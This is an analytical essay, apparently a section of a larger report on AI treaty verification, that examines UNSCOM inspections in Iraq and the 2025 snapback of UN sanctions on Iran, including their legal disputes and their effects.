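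UNSCOM had about 200 long-term staff, brought in some 700 visiting specialists a year, and spent only around $35 million annually. That budget left out much of the real cost, because governments paid the salaries of most of the experts and provided the surveillance planes, cameras and laboratory work free of charge. They typically lent people for three to six months, which was too short to learn how Iraq's programmes worked. Governments also supplied intelligence, and UNSCOM conceded that it could not have understood as much as it did without this help. The commission therefore depended heavily on a few states, including the one most hostile to the Iraqi government.

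### What they destroyed

The best summary of the results is the UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999), the report of a panel of 20 specialists that met in early 1999 under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN. The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". Fourteen of the 20 came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, as Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, so they were partly assessing their own work, but searches after the 2003 invasion confirmed the panel's conclusion.

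UNSCOM supervised or certified the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions, more than 600 tonnes of chemical agents and some 4,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making them. The munitions figure includes empty shells. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts 40,048 munitions that remained in Iraq after the war and were destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, 21,825 of them filled.

The missile record is the most complete, and it also shows how Iraq cheated. Iraq had imported 819 missiles with ranges above the limit:

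| What happened to them | Number | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents, partly corroborated |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents, partly corroborated |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, mostly corroborated |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
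| Destroyed by Iraq in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and the remains of 83 engines |

UNSCOM was satisfied that it had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles. But Iraq still had 133 of them when the war ended, and it hid 85 (64%). The inspectors saw only 48 destroyed, and several years later they had to work out from scrap metal what had happened to the other 85.

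In late June 1991, Iraq decided to destroy some of its weapons secretly. Shortly before, after a confrontation at Abu Ghraib, IAEA inspectors had photographed nuclear weapons production equipment that Iraq had kept. Iraqi leaders seem to have concluded that they could not hide everything. They did not admit the destruction until March 1992, and they said they had kept no written or visual records because they had not expected to have to prove anything. The secret destruction breached Resolution 687, which required international supervision, but it was also real disarmament and possibly the largest single result of the inspections.

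The IAEA's nuclear work went faster. Its inspectors finished most of the destruction by the end of 1992 and had removed all weapon-usable nuclear material from Iraq by February 1994. They also used demolition to settle disputes when argument failed. Pauly describes how a team under David Kay let Iraq either give better answers about the buildings at Al-Atheer, where scientists had worked on weapon design, or have the buildings destroyed. Saddam Hussein allowed eight buildings to be demolished. The Amorim panel told the UN Security Council that some nuclear questions remained, mainly about missing documents and foreign help, but that none prevented long-term monitoring.

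UNSCOM could not get that far because its balances started from totals that Iraq had declared and UNSCOM often could not check. It still had no evidence of what had happened to about 50 conventional missile warheads, about 500 aerial bombs or over 500 tonnes of missile propellant. Iraq also said it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and argued that their contents would have decayed anyway. Inspectors then recovered a dozen similar shells, and the mustard in them was still 94 to 97% pure after seven years.

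### The biological programme and Hussein Kamel

Iraq hid its biological weapons programme more successfully than anything else. From April 1991 it admitted at most to small-scale research. Staff presented the main factory, Al-Hakam, as a civilian plant making protein from microbes, with a fake laboratory for visitors. When inspectors examined destroyed missile warheads in April 1992, Iraq hid the existence of 25 biological warheads by scattering about 25 extra nosecones among the remains of 20 chemical ones, so that the wreckage would look like 45 chemical warheads.

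The inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological program by tracing its imports. In late 1994 they discovered that in 1988 Iraq had bought 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Iraqi officials said it was for medical tests and produced supporting documents, which they later admitted they had "recreated". In April 1995 UNSCOM reported to the Council that there was a high risk that Iraq had used the material to make weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale, but denied putting them into weapons.

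Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes for years when he fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995. Within ten days, Iraq admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents, which it had previously denied. It later declared 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads, filled with agents including anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraqi officials also directed the inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm, where they found about 150 crates of documents on the banned programmes.

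Dick Cheney, as US vice president, later cited Kamel's defection as a reminder that defectors often reveal more than inspections do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) also credits the defection with exposing the hidden programmes. For the biological programme, this gets the order of events wrong. UNSCOM had identified it by April, and Iraq had confessed to production five weeks before Kamel left. The defection then revealed another important fact, that Iraq had loaded the agents into weapons. Still, the inspectors had taken more than three years to find out about a purchase of 39 tons, even though they had the right to go anywhere. UNSCOM accepted that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for its first four years, and it withdrew positive conclusions it had already reported to the Council.

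A 2004 CIA review, quoted by Pauly, called the handover of the documents "a genuine attempt to come clean" and said that major concealment ended in 1995. UNSCOM's staff were not convinced at the time. Aerial images showed that someone had removed several shipping containers from the farm shortly before the handover, and the documents in the crates had conspicuous gaps, with none from the defence ministry. After four years of lies, the inspectors had little reason to think that Iraq's latest account was the final one. From then on, they investigated the concealment as well as the weapons.

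### How the inspections broke down

Iraq had blocked inspectors from the beginning, but in the early years it usually backed down. In September 1991 it held a team of inspectors in a car park for four days because they would not give back documents about its nuclear programme. According to UNSCOM's chronology, Iraq let them leave with the documents after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement by its members. The threat was credible then, and the Council was united behind it.

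The later confrontations were harder to resolve because they involved organizations closer to Saddam. UNSCOM had concluded that the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard ran the concealment, and in March 1996 it began asking to inspect their premises. Iraq refused access to several of them, and long stand-offs followed that June and July. The UN Security Council called this "a clear violation" of its resolutions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists further condemnations in 1997. Inspectors who did get in commonly found that files were missing, rooms had been emptied and computers had been wiped.

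Iraq's explanation was that the inspections were a cover for American espionage, and there was a good deal of truth in it. Coe and Vaynman, drawing mostly on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, recount that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Throughout this period, the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons, also protected Saddam, so an inspector who learned how it moved documents could learn how it guarded him. Inspecting the presidential palaces posed the same problem, because they were large enough to hide a weapons programme and Saddam lived in them.

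Coe and Vaynman model this problem mathematically. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects a state's cheating. To deter cheating, τ must be at least some level τ₁. But more open monitoring also reveals more about the state's defences, and above some level τ₂ the other side would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. An agreement based on inspections can therefore exist only if τ₁ ≤ τ₂. They argue that τ₁ was above τ₂ in Iraq, because past deception had made very intrusive inspections necessary and an American campaign to remove Saddam made even moderate ones dangerous.

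The model fits the later years well, but Coe and Vaynman overstate their case when they argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect the regime and not because it had anything to hide. Iraq hid an entire biological weapons programme until 1995, and that year it imported prohibited missile gyroscopes. In July 1998, an inspector at air force headquarters found a document about the use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it and refused to return it. It suggested that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so 6,000 more were unaccounted for. Iraq was certainly hiding the document, although it probably made Iraq look guiltier than it was, since no stockpile turned up after 2003.

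By this stage UNSCOM expected Iraq to block the sensitive visits, and it treated the refusals as evidence of non-compliance. This was legally correct, since the resolutions gave Iraq no grounds to refuse, but the refusals turned out to be nearly useless for judging whether Iraq still had weapons. An AI treaty that makes refusing inspection a breach in itself could run into the same problem. The other parties would not have to guess why a government refused, but they might punish one that was only protecting unrelated secrets.

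Meanwhile the Council was splitting over what Iraq should get for cooperating. By 1994 France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions in stages as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, went further and rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, which came close to repudiating paragraph 22. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made removing Saddam's government official American policy. Iraq could now plausibly argue that compliance would gain it nothing.

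Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections on 5 August 1998. That month it demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that this reversed the burden of proof, and that Iraq controlled most of the evidence. Under threat of American and British attack, Iraq announced on 14 November that it would cooperate again, but the cooperation did not last. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain began several days of air strikes known as Operation Desert Fox.

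The inspectors withdrew ahead of the bombing and Iraq then refused to let them back, as IPS reported in 1999, though people often describe this as Iraq expelling them. The distinction matters in judging the strikes as enforcement, because they were meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections but ended the inspections altogether, along with the cameras, import checks and helicopter flights that had monitored Iraqi industry. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, explained afterwards that sanctions alone had been enough to bear, and that having inspectors as well was too much.

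### UNMOVIC and the invasion

The Council took a year to agree on a replacement. Amorim's panel had recommended a stronger monitoring system that would keep investigating the unresolved questions and, in a passage Springer quotes, said it should be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. In June 1999 the permanent members were still arguing. Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Tentatively Considers Iraq Policy Options Amidst New UNSCOM Controversy* (1999) describes a British and Dutch draft that offered Iraq a renewable 120-day suspension of sanctions. In December the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Britain's official Iraq Inquiry notes that the Council acknowledged Iraq's progress but held that the conditions for lifting sanctions did not yet exist. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three more years.

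Iraq relented in November 2002, when American forces were gathering for an invasion and the Council had passed Resolution 1441. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and produce people for interview, but there was little left to find. The inspectors' main concrete result was to start dismantling missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre range limit by about 30 kilometres. One type was a version of the Samoud, which UNSCOM had been watching since the 1990s, when Iraq declared its range as 149 kilometres. A country can declare itself just under any numerical limit and later exceed it, and a cap on training compute would have the same problem.

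The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, less than four months after inspections resumed. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman's summary. Iraq had kept the expertise, they add, and planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

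### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) offers the best-known explanation of why Iraq failed to convince anyone that it had disarmed. Iraq's leaders wanted the sanctions to end, but both of their options made Iraq look guilty, even when it had nothing more to give up. Each new admission about past programmes proved that they had been lying and made the Council less likely to lift sanctions. If they kept denying, the inspectors' unanswered questions would also keep the sanctions in place.

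Recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American forces captured in 2003, show his advisers discussing this problem. At a May 1995 meeting described by Pauly, Aziz wanted to admit the biological programme because France and Russia could not defend Iraq while such a large gap remained. Kamel, who fled three months later, opposed admitting that Iraq had put the agents into warheads and suggested asking the specialists for another way to explain 17 tons of biological material. In July Iraq did roughly this, admitting production but denying weapons, in line with its general rule of admitting only what the inspectors could already show they knew.

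The secret destruction of 1991 made the dilemma much worse. Iraq had destroyed the records along with the weapons, so after 1995 it often could not document an honest account. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, which summarises a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, officials also went on acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. In Pauly's account of her argument, subordinates feared that a new disclosure might anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. Inspectors would have found it hard to tell this fear from deceit.

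Pauly accepts the dilemma but thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that the United States never gave Iraq a credible assurance that the punishment would stop if it complied. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had handed over his weapons and had not received even a piece of bread in exchange. By the mid-1990s he was telling them that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Shortly before the final break in 1998, he assured them that Iraq had "nothing; not even one screw" left to hide.

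These remarks are unusually good evidence because Saddam was speaking in private to men who already knew a lot about the programmes. But he had an interest in persuading his colleagues that the deadlock was America's fault, and when he complained in 1991 that he had given the inspectors everything, Iraq was still hiding a good deal from them. Pauly also acknowledges that his theory fails to explain why Saddam let inspectors back in 2002, when the American promise not to attack was less credible than ever. The most likely reason is that the threat of invasion had become much greater, so threats could still influence Iraq even when it had no faith in assurances.

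Greater candour from Iraq might not have prevented the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into a security school, who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American power. A convincing account of the 1991 destruction could have made a difference if the security school is right, but probably not if the hegemony school is. The hegemony school's view looks hard to dismiss by 2002, since President George W. Bush said publicly that April that he had decided Saddam "needs to go". But in the mid-1990s, before regime change was official policy, a full and early confession might well have won enough support on the Council to ease the sanctions.

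### Did the pressure work?

Those who say that sanctions and inspections worked are largely right about disarmament, since Iraq ended up without the weapons the Council had told it to give up. Pauly calls this a non-proliferation success that the governments applying the pressure failed to recognise. The timing suggests that inspections had an effect of their own, because Iraq began secretly destroying weapons only weeks after the confrontation at Abu Ghraib. If fear of war had been enough by itself, Iraq would presumably have handed everything over in April.

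The sanctions' contribution is much harder to judge. They gave Iraq a reason to cooperate as long as its leaders believed the sanctions could end, roughly until 1995. After that, they mainly kept Iraq poor and short of military equipment. Ordinary Iraqis suffered most of the harm, and Saddam at first declined a 1995 UN offer to let Iraq use up to $1 billion every ninety days for food and medicine. The bombing of 1991 had also wrecked much of the nuclear programme before any inspector arrived, so the war accounts for some of Iraq's disarmament.

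The cheater's dilemma therefore explains a failure at the last of the four steps. Inspectors detected the violations, if slowly, the UN Security Council condemned them, and heavy penalties were already in force. Iraq then largely complied, but there was no agreed standard for deciding when it had done so. Amorim's panel told the Council that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors search a whole country for things that are easy to hide, and that how much to accept is a political choice, which the Council never made. A rule that eased sanctions by fixed amounts as Iraq completed specific tasks, roughly what France and Russia favoured, would have given Iraq some reason to continue complying. It would also have required the United States to give up its power to block relief.

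Easing the sanctions would have been risky, since the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam meant to restart the weapons programmes once the sanctions ended. Inspectors would have had to stay, perhaps for decades, and remain good at their job. In January 1999 UNSCOM estimated that long-term monitoring would need more than 350 staff, most on UN contracts rather than on loan from governments, and would cost more than $75 million a year, not counting the surveillance aircraft.

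## The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

Saddam Hussein's government could not count on relief from sanctions, because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. In the negotiations for the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would agree to limit its nuclear programme only if the Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. But Western governments could not count on restoring those sanctions if Iran later cheated, because Russia or China could veto any new resolution.

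The negotiators' solution was the snapback, a rule under which suspended sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) used it in 2025, and the sanctions returned in 30 days despite Russian and Chinese opposition. The Council had taken 322 days after the 2006 referral to impose the first of those sanctions. A year after the snapback, however, Russia and China still denied that the sanctions existed, and nobody at the UN was investigating breaches. There was little sign that the sanctions had changed what Iran or its trading partners did.

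### How the clause works

The UN Security Council endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015 in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which includes the full text as an annex. The parties to the deal, formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. Iran's commitments included running no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years and enriching uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years. The Council ended the sanctions on 16 January 2016, the day the deal took full effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

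A party that thinks another is breaking the deal takes its complaint first to a Joint Commission of all the parties. If that fails, the party can go to the foreign ministers. Either side of the dispute can also ask a three-member Advisory Board for a non-binding opinion. Each side chooses one member, and the third is independent. If the complaining party is still dissatisfied and considers the matter "significant non-performance", it can stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

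| Stage | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Joint Commission discusses the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, the Advisory Board or both consider it | 15 days |
| Joint Commission considers the Board's opinion | 5 days |
| Security Council votes on continuing sanctions relief | 30 days |
| Total | 65 days |

In the last stage, the snapback, the Council has to vote within 30 days of the notice on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted a draft after ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The state that gave the notice can halt the process by telling the Council that the problem is resolved. The returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that were lawful when the parties signed them, which was meant to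 reassure companies considering business in Iran.

The clause has the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, rather than on whether to impose sanctions. A veto or a failure to agree, which would normally leave the accused state unpunished, therefore leaves it under sanctions. A draft to continue relief needs nine votes and no veto, so the United States, Britain or France could defeat it alone. Sedehi's legal analysis, *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". Russia and China cannot use their vetoes to protect Iran, because there is no sanctions resolution to block.

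To start the process, a party only has to notify the Council of an issue that it "believes" amounts to significant non-performance. Neither the IAEA nor anyone else needs to have found non-compliance. The clause therefore lets a single government decide that there is a breach, which is the second of the four steps from suspicion to remedy, and makes the third step, imposing a consequence, nearly automatic.

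The clause can restore only penalties that the Council has already agreed on, so a new treaty could not copy it without first negotiating the sanctions. The clause also works only against Iran. Iran could use the dispute procedure too, but taking a complaint to the Security Council would bring sanctions on itself. Its real remedy against a breach by another party was to stop complying, and the deal records Iran's warning that it would do so if the United States brought back its own sanctions.

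The clause was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect. Unless the old sanctions had returned by then, Resolution 2231 would end and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. The Council added that the deal's provisions should not be treated as setting precedents for any other state. An AI treaty could still include a similar clause, but the Council's statement suggests that the major powers did not want to use such clauses routinely.

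On paper, the procedure takes 65 days. The hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a procedure this fast could impose penalties before the training run ended if another party noticed the cluster in the first 80 days. But neither attempt to use the clause on Iran followed that timetable.

### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would no longer take part in the deal, and he reimposed American sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about another year, but from July 2019 the IAEA verified that it was exceeding them. In August 2020, two months before UN restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional weapons were due to expire, the United States notified the Council of Iran's non-performance and invoked the snapback.

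The American legal argument relied on Resolution 2231, which names the United States among the deal's participants. The Council had never amended that list. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the deal's remaining parties and the Council's president rejected the argument because the United States had stopped participating two years earlier. The United States still declared on 19 September 2020 that the sanctions were back. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wrote that he could not proceed while the matter was uncertain. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

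Both readings of the text were at least arguable, and no court or arbitrator had the authority to choose between them. The US attempt in 2020 failed because almost nobody else acted as if it had succeeded. Even an automatic clause works only if others recognize that it has been triggered, because UN staff have to put the lists of sanctioned people and companies back into use and governments have to enforce them. The United States could not secure that recognition alone, even as a permanent member of the Security Council with the world's largest economy.

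### The European attempt in 2025

The E3 had started the deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, months before the American attempt. Within three weeks the parties had extended the discussion indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The E3 notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025. The stages before notification, which should have taken at most 35 days, had lasted 2,053.

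The E3 had some good reasons to wait before triggering the snapback. Their notice, published by the UN as *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), describes talks in 2021 and 2022 that could have restored the deal and brought the United States back into it. They blame Iran for twice rejecting workable texts. They could use the snapback only once, and Iran had said in advance that it would respond by abandoning its commitments, so the threat was probably more useful to them than the sanctions.

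The E3 had to decide whether to use the clause before it expired. When they gave notice, it had 51 days left, and the process would take 30. The timing also meant the process would end before Russia took over the Council's rotating presidency on 1 October. This may have mattered to the E3, because the Council's president had opposed the American attempt in 2020.

Iran's breaches were easy to prove. It had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). It was also enriching some uranium to 60%, running prohibited centrifuge cascades at its Fordow site and refusing the additional monitoring it had accepted in 2015. IAEA reports had documented all this since 2019, and Iran had publicly announced that it was reducing its compliance. Iran argued that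 the American withdrawal entitled it to do so.

The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored IAEA access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, 12 days into the process, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections, which Iran had suspended after the Israeli and American air strikes in June. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) says that the text was never made public and that the two sides described it somewhat differently. The agreement gave no timetable for access to the bombed sites, and the E3 judged it insufficient. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested that he and the French had also made progress on a framework for an extension, but that France could not get American approval.

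The Cairo agreement is perhaps the best evidence that the threat of snapback influenced Iran's behaviour. In *The Ripple Effect of UN Sanctions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Takeyh attributes Iran's openness to talks that summer partly to fear of further attacks and partly to concern about the return of the UN resolutions. It is hard to tell how much each contributed.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, submitted a draft to continue the sanctions relief, as Resolution 2231 required. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 26 September the Council voted on a Chinese and Russian draft that would have extended the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months,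 until 18 April 2026. It failed with exactly the same votes.

Neither draft came close to the nine votes it needed, so the Western members did not need to use their vetoes. The clause still determined the outcome. If the nine members who voted against relief had instead proposed new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed the proposal.

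The UN sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT, so some accounts give the date as 28 September. The EU restored its own sanctions on 29 September, according to *Iran*, an analysis by OSW, a research centre funded by the Polish government.

### The dispute over legal validity

The *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) from China, Iran and Russia argues that the European notice of 28 August was invalid, that the sanctions therefore never returned, and that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule. The last claim depends on the first, because the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned. If the notice was valid, the sanctions have no end date and the Council is still responsible for the issue, whereas if it was void, both the resolution and the Council's responsibility ended on 18 October.

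One of their arguments is that the E3 had broken the deal themselves and so had lost the right to complain. The E3 had promised Iran economic benefits that it largely did not receive after the American withdrawal, and they had kept some of their own sanctions. Sedehi explains that this is a version of the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a party that violates an agreement cannot rely on its rights under that agreement. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss a case at the outset on this ground, but has left open whether a state could raise the doctrine later in the proceedings.

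This complaint has some merit. The E3 told the Council that they had "consistently upheld their commitments", but the deal required the EU to lift its remaining proliferation sanctions by October 2023, and the EU kept them. The E3 could reply that the deal allows a party with an unresolved complaint to stop performing its side. But it allows this only after the dispute procedure is complete, and the two sides disagree about whether it was.

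China, Iran and Russia say the E3 never exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. Sedehi thinks the notification rule has to be read together with the deal's earlier stages, since the deal is annexed to the resolution. Sedehi also says the Joint Commission never met on the E3's complaint. But the E3 cite a meeting on 26 February 2020, which the Commission's chair described as a follow-up to the complaint, and further meetings that September and December. The parties did skip the Advisory Board, but the deal makes it optional, and Iran could have asked for it at any time in five years.

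Still, the E3 are in an awkward position because, as Sedehi points out, Iran now uses their own earlier argument against them. When Iran first justified its breaches by pointing to the American withdrawal, the E3 replied that Iran had not exhausted the dispute procedure.

Iran also relies on the events of 2020. In an October 2025 letter, its Foreign Ministry claimed that the Council had then "confirmed" that the United States lacked standing, and that the European notice was just as baseless. The comparison is weak because the Council never voted on the American claim, and because the United States had openly left the deal, while the E3 had stayed in and Iran had continued to negotiate with them as parties to it.

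The E3's case is simpler. Their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) says they followed the resolution "to the letter": they gave notice, the Council rejected the draft that would have continued relief, and 30 days passed. It adds that the Council's decisions bind all UN members, including Iran, Russia and China. Britain's representative told the Council that the resolution requires only a participant's notice of what it believes to be significant non-performance.

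The E3 have the better reading of the text. The resolution attaches few conditions to a notice, and the Council held the vote that a notice requires. Russia took part but insisted that it did not recognise the process. The UN Secretariat then reinstated the sanctions lists, which it had declined to do in 2020. Iran has a stronger case on fairness, though the clause does not make fairness to Iran a condition. The United States left the deal first, while Iran was complying, and the clause provided no penalty for that.

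No court has ruled on the dispute, which repeatedly interrupts the Council's work. China, Iran and Russia have told the IAEA that its mandate to report to the Council under Resolution 2231 has ended. When the Council met on 10 July 2026, Russia objected that the agenda item did not exist and demanded a vote on whether to hold the meeting. The United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, an automatic transcript, gives the result as 11 for, 2 against and 2 abstentions. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so Russia and China can block most Council action on Iran but not discussion of it.

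### Sanctions without investigators

The snapback restored the Council's Iran sanctions committee, often called the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it. The committee is supposed to add names to the sanctions list, decide on exemptions and follow up on reported breaches. All 15 Council members sit on it and it decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Sedehi notes that even a meeting's agenda needs everyone's agreement. In September 2026 the committee still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

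The snapback also revived the mandate of the Panel of Experts on Iran. Guterres proposed members, but the Council never approved them. Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that appointments also need consensus. Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026, with 11 members voting for it and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The veto ended the panel, which had had no experts since its revival.

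Jennifer Locetta, the US deputy ambassador, accused Russia and China of using the veto to hide their own banned dealings with Iran, which the experts would have exposed. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the draft had no legal basis because the snapback was illegal. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) quotes both. Locetta's explanation is plausible, since China buys most of Iran's oil and Russia had promised Iran closer military cooperation. Nebenzia's position is at least consistent, because a government that denies the sanctions exist would contradict itself by voting to monitor them.

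Russia had done something similar in March 2024, when its veto ended the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Russia did not deny that those sanctions were in force, and it had voted for them. Two years later, Young told the Council on Britain's behalf, in *Russia’s veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*, that the veto had "hollowed out our collective ability to respond" to North Korea's weapons programmes. On Iran, by contrast, Russia and China prevented a panel from starting work. Locetta also complained of delayed or refused appointments to the expert panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic, so the problem seems to go beyond nuclear cases.

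These vetoes point to a gap in the snapback's design: the negotiators protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the staff, committee decisions and yearly renewals that make sanctions work. A resolution could in principle have given the panel a permanent mandate, or let the Secretary-General appoint its members without the Council's consent. Resolution 2231 instead restored the earlier rules, which the Council had written when the permanent members agreed about Iran.

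After the veto, the American delegation said it would stop trying to set up the panel and focus on finding a chair for the committee and updating the sanctions list, Anadolu Agency reported. Both steps also need Russian and Chinese consent. By 1 October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The Associated Press mentions as a possible model the monitoring team that a group of states created for North Korea after the 2024 veto. Such a team can collect and publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and the governments it accuses can easily dismiss it as partisan.

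### Chinese oil and other trade

The restored sanctions mainly cover arms, sensitive technology and the assets of listed people and companies. They do not ban buying Iranian oil. Takeyh describes them as less about economics than security, and adds that it is unclear who will carry out the cargo inspections they allow. Iran was already under heavy American sanctions when the UN sanctions returned, so the additional economic pressure was probably modest outside Europe.

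China was buying about 90% of Iran's oil exports at the time, at a discount. *China’s Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (Gnana, 2026) reports that these purchases had fallen by nearly half by late August 2026. But the comparison starts with the outbreak of the war on 28 February 2026, five months after the snapback. If the UN sanctions had caused the decline, it should have begun in the autumn of 2025.

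The war provides more direct explanations for the decline in Iran's oil trade with China. *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Iranian oil was piling up at sea in July because China's independent refiners had found cheaper crude from Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. On 13 July the United States reimposed a naval blockade on Iran. In August, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reported that the blockade had cut shipments and pushed up prices, on top of earlier wartime damage to Iran's energy industry. American sanctions and warships did not depend on the snapback, and they seem to have affected this trade far more than anything the UN did.

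The snapback might have lowered the price of Iran's oil more than the amount it sold. Takeyh noted a fear in Iran that China would demand steeper discounts now that Iran was more isolated. The blockade has made this difficult to test, because scarcity pushes prices up.

Arms transfers would be a better measure, since the UN sanctions do prohibit them. OSW predicted that Iran's established methods of evasion and its cooperation with China and Russia would limit the sanctions' effect in the short term. Without the Panel of Experts, which would have been the natural body to check for illegal shipments, the lack of UN reports on them is not evidence that the embargo is working.

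The clearest change was in Europe. The EU's restored measures restrict finance, trade and transport with Iran, and European companies have to obey them regardless of Russia's position on the snapback. European governments could have imposed these measures without the UN, but the restored resolutions gave them a firmer legal basis.

### Iran's nuclear conduct

The restored resolutions oblige Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment. Takeyh sees this as a significant change, because the 2015 deal had accepted some enrichment and a complete halt had since been mainly an American demand. Iran has rejected the obligation. It is unclear whether Iran is enriching uranium now. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, told the Council in July 2026 that the IAEA had lost track of nuclear material and equipment at all of Iran's declared facilities. The agency thought it could not restore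 this knowledge. If enrichment has slowed, the bombing of the plants is a much more likely cause than the sanctions.

Iran's cooperation with inspectors got worse after the snapback. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, which it had signed less than three weeks earlier. The Congressional Research Service notes that Iran also ended all the transparency measures it had accepted under the 2015 deal, citing the deal's dispute clause. Iran had already stopped most of those measures, including the Additional Protocol, in February 2021, so this second decision had limited practical effect. But it had previously treated them as something it might resume, and the snapback removed what remained of the deal that required them.

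The worst predictions about Iran's reaction have not come true so far. Some Iranian officials had warned that Iran might leave the NPT, but President Masoud Pezeshkian ruled that out on 26 September 2025, the day before the sanctions returned, and Iran was still bound by the treaty in October 2026.

If the E3 had done nothing, Resolution 2231 would have expired on 18 October 2025, the legal demand that Iran stop enrichment would have ended permanently, and the Council would have removed Iran's nuclear programme from its agenda. The IAEA could still have made its referral in September 2026, but the Council would have had no sanctions in place, and Russia and China could have vetoed new ones. The snapback prevented all of this, at least in the view of most Council members, and that is a substantial legal achievement.

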